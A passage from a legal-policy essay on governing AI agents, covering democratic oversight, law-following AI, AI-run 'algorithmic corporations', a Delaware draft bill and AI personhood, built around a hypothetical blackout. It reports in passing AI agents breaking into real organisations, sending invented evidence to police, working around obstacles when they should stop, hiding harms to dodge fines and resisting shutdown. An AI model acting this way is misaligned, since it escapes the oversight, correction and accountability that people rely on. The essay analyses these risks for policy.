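Someone who thinks existing law is enough could object that democracies rarely vote on technical questions. Voters elect a legislature, which passes general laws and leaves courts and agencies to apply them. Elected legislators can change the negligence rules that might compensate the clinic, and Congress gave the FTC the powers it is using to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, AI agents are already under democratic control, as lifts and medicines are.

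Much of this is right. Democracy needs delegation as well as participation, because few people have the time or knowledge to supervise every complex technology, and many would rather not. Voters should not have to decide the settings of a battery agent, for example. California's AB 316 also shows that legislators can change liability law for AI when they see a problem.

Delegation is democratic only if the people who delegate can see the results and take the power back. These conditions are hard to meet for AI agents. A legislature that receives only anonymised totals can't easily tell whether its law is working. An agency can decline to act, or may lack the legal authority to act. Courts and agencies have hardly any law to apply on some questions, such as how much of the work of building new AI models developers may hand over to AI.

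Unlike delegation, participation also lets people show how much they care about an issue and reduces the risk that intermediaries will water down what they want. The votes on data centres did this, whatever their effect on agents. Politicians in both parties now know that the AI industry can lose almost anywhere it is on the ballot.

### Too slow, or too revealing?

Another objection is that public control can't keep up with AI agents. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, accept that agents act far faster than periodic reviews can follow. But they warn that the usual answer, having more software supervise the agents, leaves people less to decide with each added layer. They would have humans set and record each agent's goals, and keep humans in charge of audits.

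Legislatures can decide in advance, so they don't have to act as fast as an agent. Under the Texas law on disconnecting data centres, for example, a utility can act within minutes. A legislative committee could spend two years considering a limit on battery charging, and software could then enforce it by stopping an excessive command in a fraction of a second. Elected people would still have chosen the limit, which should satisfy Almeida and colleagues.

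Deciding in advance is much harder when nobody foresees the danger. Legislators could not have written a rule about agents' improvised message boards before anyone had seen such a board. For such cases, a statute can let an official order a temporary stop and require the official to explain it to a court or committee within days. Agents could also speed up the slow parts of oversight. A committee with a small staff might use one to compare every safety framework that developers publish and list what has changed, as long as a person checks the passages that matter.

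The objection about secrecy is stronger. A detailed report on how an agent broke into a server could help others do the same, especially before the owner has fixed the weakness. Companies may also report less if they expect their reports to be made public immediately. These are good reasons to withhold some details, at least for a while, but they don't justify permanently withholding the company's name and the type of incident, which is roughly what New York's annual report will do.

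American air accident investigations show that narrower secrecy can work. The law forbids investigators to release cockpit voice recordings, but they publish the relevant parts of the transcript, along with the airline's name, the cause of the crash and their recommendations. Once repairs were finished, an AI incident office could similarly publish who was involved and what went wrong, but withhold the attack commands.

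## Should an AI system have legal duties or a company of its own?

Laws on accidents, company boards and incident reports place duties on people, or on companies that people run. Some researchers think this won't be enough once AI agents do long and complicated work with little supervision. One proposal would place legal duties on the agents without giving them rights. Another would let agents run companies that people own. The most ambitious would make some AI systems legal persons, with rights as well as duties.

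All of these ideas face a hard test when an AI system causes more damage than its business can pay for. Suppose the energy-services firm takes on many more buildings, and one night its battery agent blacks out half a city. The losses are $10 million, but the business the agent runs has only $2 million. Either someone else pays the remaining $8 million or the victims go without it.

### Duties without rights

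*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, but only within the law. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal too much harm. A henchman might refuse to commit an obvious theft but commit one that nobody was likely to detect.

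O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents in government. A leader who plans something illegal needs many officials to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If AI agents that follow illegal orders held those jobs, that obstacle would disappear. Suing afterwards is also a weak remedy, because immunity rules often protect the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents to pass a test of how well they follow the law before exercising dangerous government powers. They are less sure about private companies, where a licensing system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow, and how reliably.

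O'Keefe and colleagues propose making an agent a "legal actor". The law would treat the agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. Young children are in roughly the reverse position, since they have rights but few duties. The main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention only to reject as a model. They leave open whether an AI system could have interests that deserve protection.

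They favor imposing duties for a practical reason, which is that an agent can read a law and change what it does. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think the law could reasonably require it to do so.

People would still have legal duties if agents had them too. The law could apply to anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, while a deployer might be strictly liable if they don't. Courts could release people from contracts that a lawbreaking agent tricked them into. Manufacturers might design chips that run only certified agents.

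Giving an agent its own duty would be useful in claims for vicarious liability, even though an agent without property can't pay damages. An AI agent now has no liability that a court could pass on to another party. If the battery agent had a duty of care, a court could find that it had broken that duty and make the energy-services firm pay.

### When the law is unclear, or two laws conflict

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but today's models can read statutes and court rulings in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They expect agents to consult a lawyer in hard cases. They don't expect perfect obedience, and think an agent should perhaps be able to take some legal risks, as people do.

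When the law is unclear, an agent that relies on its own reading might act on a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares. It could instead predict what a court would decide, as American federal judges do when a case depends on a point of state law that the state's highest court hasn't settled. In making that prediction, the agent would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Prediction is less useful for the many questions about government power that never reach a court.

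This method could also make individual judges very powerful, because one ruling might change what millions of agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Predicting a court's decision doesn't help much when two laws conflict. An American court may order a company to hand over records that European privacy law forbids it to send. Courts on each side would probably apply their own law, so an AI agent could predict both rulings correctly and still have no basis for choosing between them. The safest general rule is to stop and ask a human. But an agent that controls a hospital's power supply can't always wait for an answer, and doing nothing may also break a law. Someone would have to decide in advance which duty comes first, and that should be a legislature where lives are at stake.

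An agent can also understand the law perfectly and still be wrong about the facts. In the tests that led Claude to break into real organisations, Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Breaking into a simulated computer is legal, so a law-following agent might have done the same. The false murder tip is a better argument for the proposal. Sending invented evidence to homicide detectives may be a crime, and checking the plan against criminal law should have caught that.

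The blackout falls somewhere in between. No statute in the example limits how many batteries may charge at once, so the agent would have had to work out from the general duty of care that its plan was dangerous. It could have done that only if it had known which buildings shared a transformer.

### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose controlling AI agents through property. Their algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", is owned by humans and managed by AI. The owners must disclose who they are, unlike the owners of many American LLCs, and a sale of the company takes effect only when it is publicly recorded.

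The owners put assets in the company's name and give the company's master key to an AI manager. The company can then own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. An act legally counts as the company's only if it carries a digital certificate made with that key or a limited token. The company can't avoid liability for a certified act by arguing that a junior agent went beyond its instructions, although an ordinary employer sometimes can if an employee did something far outside the job.

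The registry could also publish each agent's limits, so that an order above an agent's spending cap would fail, as a card payment over the limit does.

The certificate rule suits contracts better than accidents, because accident victims have no chance to refuse an unsigned act. If unsigned acts never counted as the company's, owners would benefit when their agents' most dangerous acts went unsigned. The law would need a separate rule making a company responsible for harm its agents cause, whether or not the act was signed.

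If an A-corp did harm, the victim would sue it and a court could seize its assets. Its owners would have limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues defend for two reasons. First, owners would still be liable for their own carelessness, and courts could reach their other property if they had abused the company form. Second, limited liability would encourage people to register agents they might otherwise run anonymously. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

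### Would penalties change the agents' behaviour?

The A-corp depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the "resource constraint thesis". Whatever an agent's goal, it needs money, electricity and compute to reach it. A court that takes the company's money makes the goal harder to reach, so an agent that plans well will avoid acts likely to end in a penalty. The agent doesn't have to feel fear or want anything in the human sense. As evidence, Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already change their approach when a tool is slow or unavailable. They have also built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs change.

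They expect competition to deal with agents that plan badly. In their example, one copy of Claude controls a company and is trying to book a flight to Istanbul when a second copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, offers to help. If the first copy hands over full control, the second may spend the company's money on the wrong flight. A sensible manager would first give the second copy a small task, such as comparing the prices of cars to the airport. Companies that hand out control carelessly would run out of money and close. Those that survived would have agents that work towards the same goals, and a penalty on such a company would affect the agents that could have prevented the harm.

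The threat of losing its company's money could plausibly deter an AI agent if the company is well funded, has long-term plans and is likely to be caught. Otherwise, the case for deterrence is much weaker. An agent whose task ends tonight has little reason to protect the company from a court judgment next year. An agent can also protect the company's money just as effectively by hiding a harm as by preventing it. Anthropic's October report found Claude working around obstacles when it should have stopped, and an agent with that habit might try to get around a fine in the same way.

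Harm that exceeds the company's assets is a further problem, because the company does not bear the excess. A subsidiary with few assets may skip a cheap precaution for the same reason. Suppose a risky charging plan would earn the company $200,000 and has a 5% chance of causing the $10 million blackout. The expected damage is $500,000, but the company has only $2 million to lose, so its own expected loss is $100,000. The company therefore gains on average from taking the risk, and an agent that is better at planning will take it more reliably.

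Competition doesn't correct this, because it rewards companies that keep their money, including those whose victims never find out who harmed them. It also works through repeated failures, each of which may hurt someone, so it offers poor protection against a rare disaster.

Owners may weaken the incentive too. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose aims differ from the agent's might take out all the money and close the company. An agent that expects this has less reason to protect the company's assets from a court.

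Some AI safety researchers have a different fear, that an agent might behave well only until it has enough resources to stop doing so. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would keep them where courts can see and seize them. This is a good reason to prefer registered companies to hidden accounts, but it doesn't show that courts would act in time.

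### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a detailed draft bill dated June 2, would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its manager. At first, such companies could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which businesses try out new products under supervision and with exemptions from some rules.

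Only a company or similar entity formed in Delaware could apply. It would have to describe the agent's work, the benefit to the public, the risks to customers and outsiders, and how it would wind the business down. It would also list the state rules and licences it wants to be exempt from. An agency that enforces one of those rules could veto the exemption, and criminal and consumer protection law would always apply. A committee would normally decide within 30 days of the application, which is a short time to judge whether an agent can safely run a district's batteries.

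A successful applicant forms the AI company and becomes its only owner. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. It may do business only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a "counterparty" excludes individuals. The company must first tell them who owns it, that the test is temporary and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. The clinic wouldn't be told any of this, because it buys nothing from the agent.

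The company must have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount. It must hold at least that much in cash or in securities it can sell quickly. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

If the company met these conditions when it acted, its owner would not be liable merely because the company was its instrument or agent. The owner would lose this protection if it used the company for fraud or for a "willful" violation of law, a term the draft extends to violations the owner should have known about. The owner would also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the company was working outside its stated purpose and let it do so. The owner could still be liable under other laws for its own conduct. For example, an energy-services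 firm that built the agent without a charging limit could face a negligence claim even if it had funded the company properly.

The draft is less clear about what happens when the company runs out of money. The owner must add capital whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would require the owner of a company with $2 million to supply at least the missing $8 million after a $10 million judgment. But another section protects owners from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Victims would argue that the duty to add capital is separate from those debts, while the owner would argue that this reading makes the protection worthless. The owner could also try to dissolve the company quickly and claim that the duty had ended. The legislature should resolve this rather than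 leave it to the courts.

Even if the victims won, the owner might not have the money to pay them. When it applied, the owner would have to prove that it was itself adequately capitalised, but it could lose that capital later. Because the owner must be an entity, the people behind it would usually have limited liability of their own.

One part of the draft fills a gap by having courts presume that the agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can work out. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. They would then presume the company knew about an impossible electricity price even if nobody had read the log. But Delaware can't change federal law, so these presumptions wouldn't settle whether an agent's break-in was intentional under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

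Applicants must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent, which they would need when the test ends, or sooner if Delaware suspends it. This should exclude agents like those on Spore.fun, which even their developers can't switch off. The committee must find the applicant's plan for ending the test sufficient. But the draft doesn't require applicants to switch the agent off in front of an official, or to show that copies on other companies' machines would stop too, which would be stronger evidence than an oath.

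### Who would watch the experiment

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may join the sandbox. The voting members include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice and appointees of the governor or the secretary. Four legislators, one from each party in each house, would sit on the committee without a vote.

The committee's rules and decisions would be exempt from the procedures and court review in the state's Administrative Procedures Act, and the draft rules out any other appeal against a decision to admit or reject an applicant. Applications and companies' reports would be confidential, though the committee could publish results. A resident who learned that an AI company was about to take over the local batteries would find it very hard to discover what the company had promised or to challenge the decision in court.

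Each test may last only 24 months, which is a reason to avoid long lawsuits. It is a much stronger reason to limit appeals by rejected applicants than challenges by neighbours, because only the applicants chose to be involved. The chief justice's presence is also awkward, because disputes about the programme could reach the court that the chief justice leads.

The secretary of state would have emergency powers, including the power to suspend a test at once and order the company to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to think it is harming residents. The state would still depend on the owner to switch off the agent.

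The programme would last 30 months, so a company registered more than six months after the start would get less than the full 24 months for its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. The committee would have up to six months after the last test to publish its final report. If tests ran until the programme closed, the report might not be due until the day the Act expired or later, so legislators might have to vote on an extension without it.

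None of this is law. The June draft has no bill number or named sponsor, and because it imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. It was written for a legislature whose term ended with the November 2026 election, so supporters would have to start again with the next one.

A bill in Argentina raises the same issue. If several places allowed AI-run companies, founders could choose the one with the weakest conditions, as LoPucki warned.

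The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah moved in the opposite direction, passing laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny personhood to AI. These laws might not stop an AI-managed Delaware company from operating, because the legal person would be the company and not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address such companies more directly by barring AI systems from owning property or managing a company.

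### Personhood in pieces

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause, but by 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI. Much of the debate since has been about whether an AI system could be conscious or rational enough to count as a person.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants for practical reasons. On this view, a society can grant some of them without the others. It could, for example, let an AI system sign contracts and face penalties without giving it a vote or first deciding whether it is conscious.

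Rivers and ships show how different the bundles of legal rights and duties can be. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. The law mainly gave people duties towards the river, and didn't treat it as conscious. Ships are an example of the other half of the bundle, liability. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets the victim sue the ship itself. If nobody comes to defend it, a court can sell the ship to pay the claim.

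Leibo and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person left to sue. Under their proposal, a court could hold the system responsible, seize its funds and "arrest" its software.

The analogy with ships fails when a court tries to make an arrest. There is only one of each ship, and it can't copy itself before officers seize it. Its owner also usually wants it back and often puts up security to get it released, so the arrest helps bring a person with money to court. If an AI system has no owner, nobody would come to court or put up security for it. Its software may be freely available and worth nothing at a sale. A court could take its money only if somebody could access the account, and Spore.fun's agents keep the keys to theirs in sealed hardware.

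Even so, suing the system could help when it has money that a bank or token issuer can freeze. A court needs a legal basis for giving that money to the victims, and naming the system as a defendant would provide one. A statute that let courts seize ownerless digital property might also provide one, without treating the system as a legal person.

### Can the law punish a company with nobody in charge?

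Rajagopalan, a critic of AI-run companies, argues that legal entities work because the law can find and punish the people who hold office in them. Officers can lose their jobs and reputations, and they can go to prison, which a company can't. After Blue Bell's listeria outbreak, prosecutors charged both the company and its former president. If an AI agent fills the senior posts, there are no human officers in those posts to punish.

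Arbel and colleagues can reply that courts already hold companies responsible when nobody knows which employee did wrong. They also recall that the first corporations scandalised many lawyers, who complained that a company had no soul to damn and no body to kick. The corporation survived because it was useful and the law could govern it. But that history supports Rajagopalan's argument as much as theirs, because those corporations had human managers who could learn of a fine and worry about further ones.

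The Delaware draft would leave some people open to legal action. The owner may name a human representative, who accepts the authority of Delaware's courts, and anyone who signs a false official filing risks a charge of perjury. But the representative mainly passes on messages and acts for the owner. The representative has no duty to watch the agent, so finding them would do little to help a prosecutor.

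Punishing the software is harder still, as Schmitz and Bryson point out. After a large fine, the owner of an AI company could replace its manager with a new agent that has no record of the fine. If the new agent were more careful, it would be because the owner had lost money and chosen a better one. Much of the deterrent effect would come through the owner, as it does in an ordinary small company, and limited liability weakens that effect by capping the owner's losses.

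The strongest reply is to limit the new rules to cases where no human can be held responsible. Leibo and colleagues base their case for accountability mainly on systems whose owners are dead or impossible to identify. Rajagopalan's objection matters much less there because there is nobody to shield, though a legislature would have to stop owners from disappearing on purpose.

O'Keefe and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their proposal gives the agent duties without removing those of people. A developer could still try to escape liability by blaming the agent's breach, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. A law that imposed duties on agents should also forbid that defence, as California's AB 316 already does.

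### Who would pay the other $8 million?

None of these proposals creates new money. They differ in whose money the victims of the city blackout could reach.

| Proposal | First $2 million | Remaining $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following agent, with no company of its own | The energy-services firm | The developer, if it broke a duty of its own |
| Algorithmic corporation | The company's assets | The owners, if they were careless or abused the company form |
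| Delaware's draft | The company's assets | The owner, if it was careless or if a court enforces the duty to add capital |
| Legal status for an agent without an owner | The agent's funds, if a court can reach them | Possibly whoever released it |

A law-following agent would ideally prevent the blackout by refusing to send the commands. If it sends them anyway, a court could hold the firm liable for all $10 million, but the firm has only $2 million. Strict liability for deployers wouldn't change that. To recover the rest, the victims would need a claim against the developer, perhaps for failing to take reasonable care that the agent followed the law. That claim could fail if the developer had tested the agent well and nobody could have expected it to overlook the transformers.

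An algorithmic corporation could leave the victims worse off than they are today. If the energy-services firm ran the agent itself, it would risk everything it owns. If it moved the agent into an A-corp with $2 million, its other assets would be safe unless the victims proved that the firm had been careless or persuaded a court to disregard the A-corp's separate legal status. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do that more readily for AI companies than for others. Under current law, the cab company case suggests that thin funding alone would often not be enough to persuade a court.

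Victims of an agent without an owner could recover the least, because nobody would have a duty to add more once a court had taken the agent's $2 million. Giving the agent rights as well as duties would not increase that sum, and a right to keep its property could make the money harder to collect.

How well the Delaware General Assembly's draft protected victims would depend on how officials applied the capital rules. If the secretary of state set a minimum of $100,000 for every company, an agent that answers customers' questions would probably have enough, but one that runs half a city's batteries would not. The separate requirement of sufficient capital for the business could cover the shortfall if the committee estimated the worst damage an agent could plausibly do and required that sum before the agent started work. Some applicants would then find that their agent wasn't worth running.
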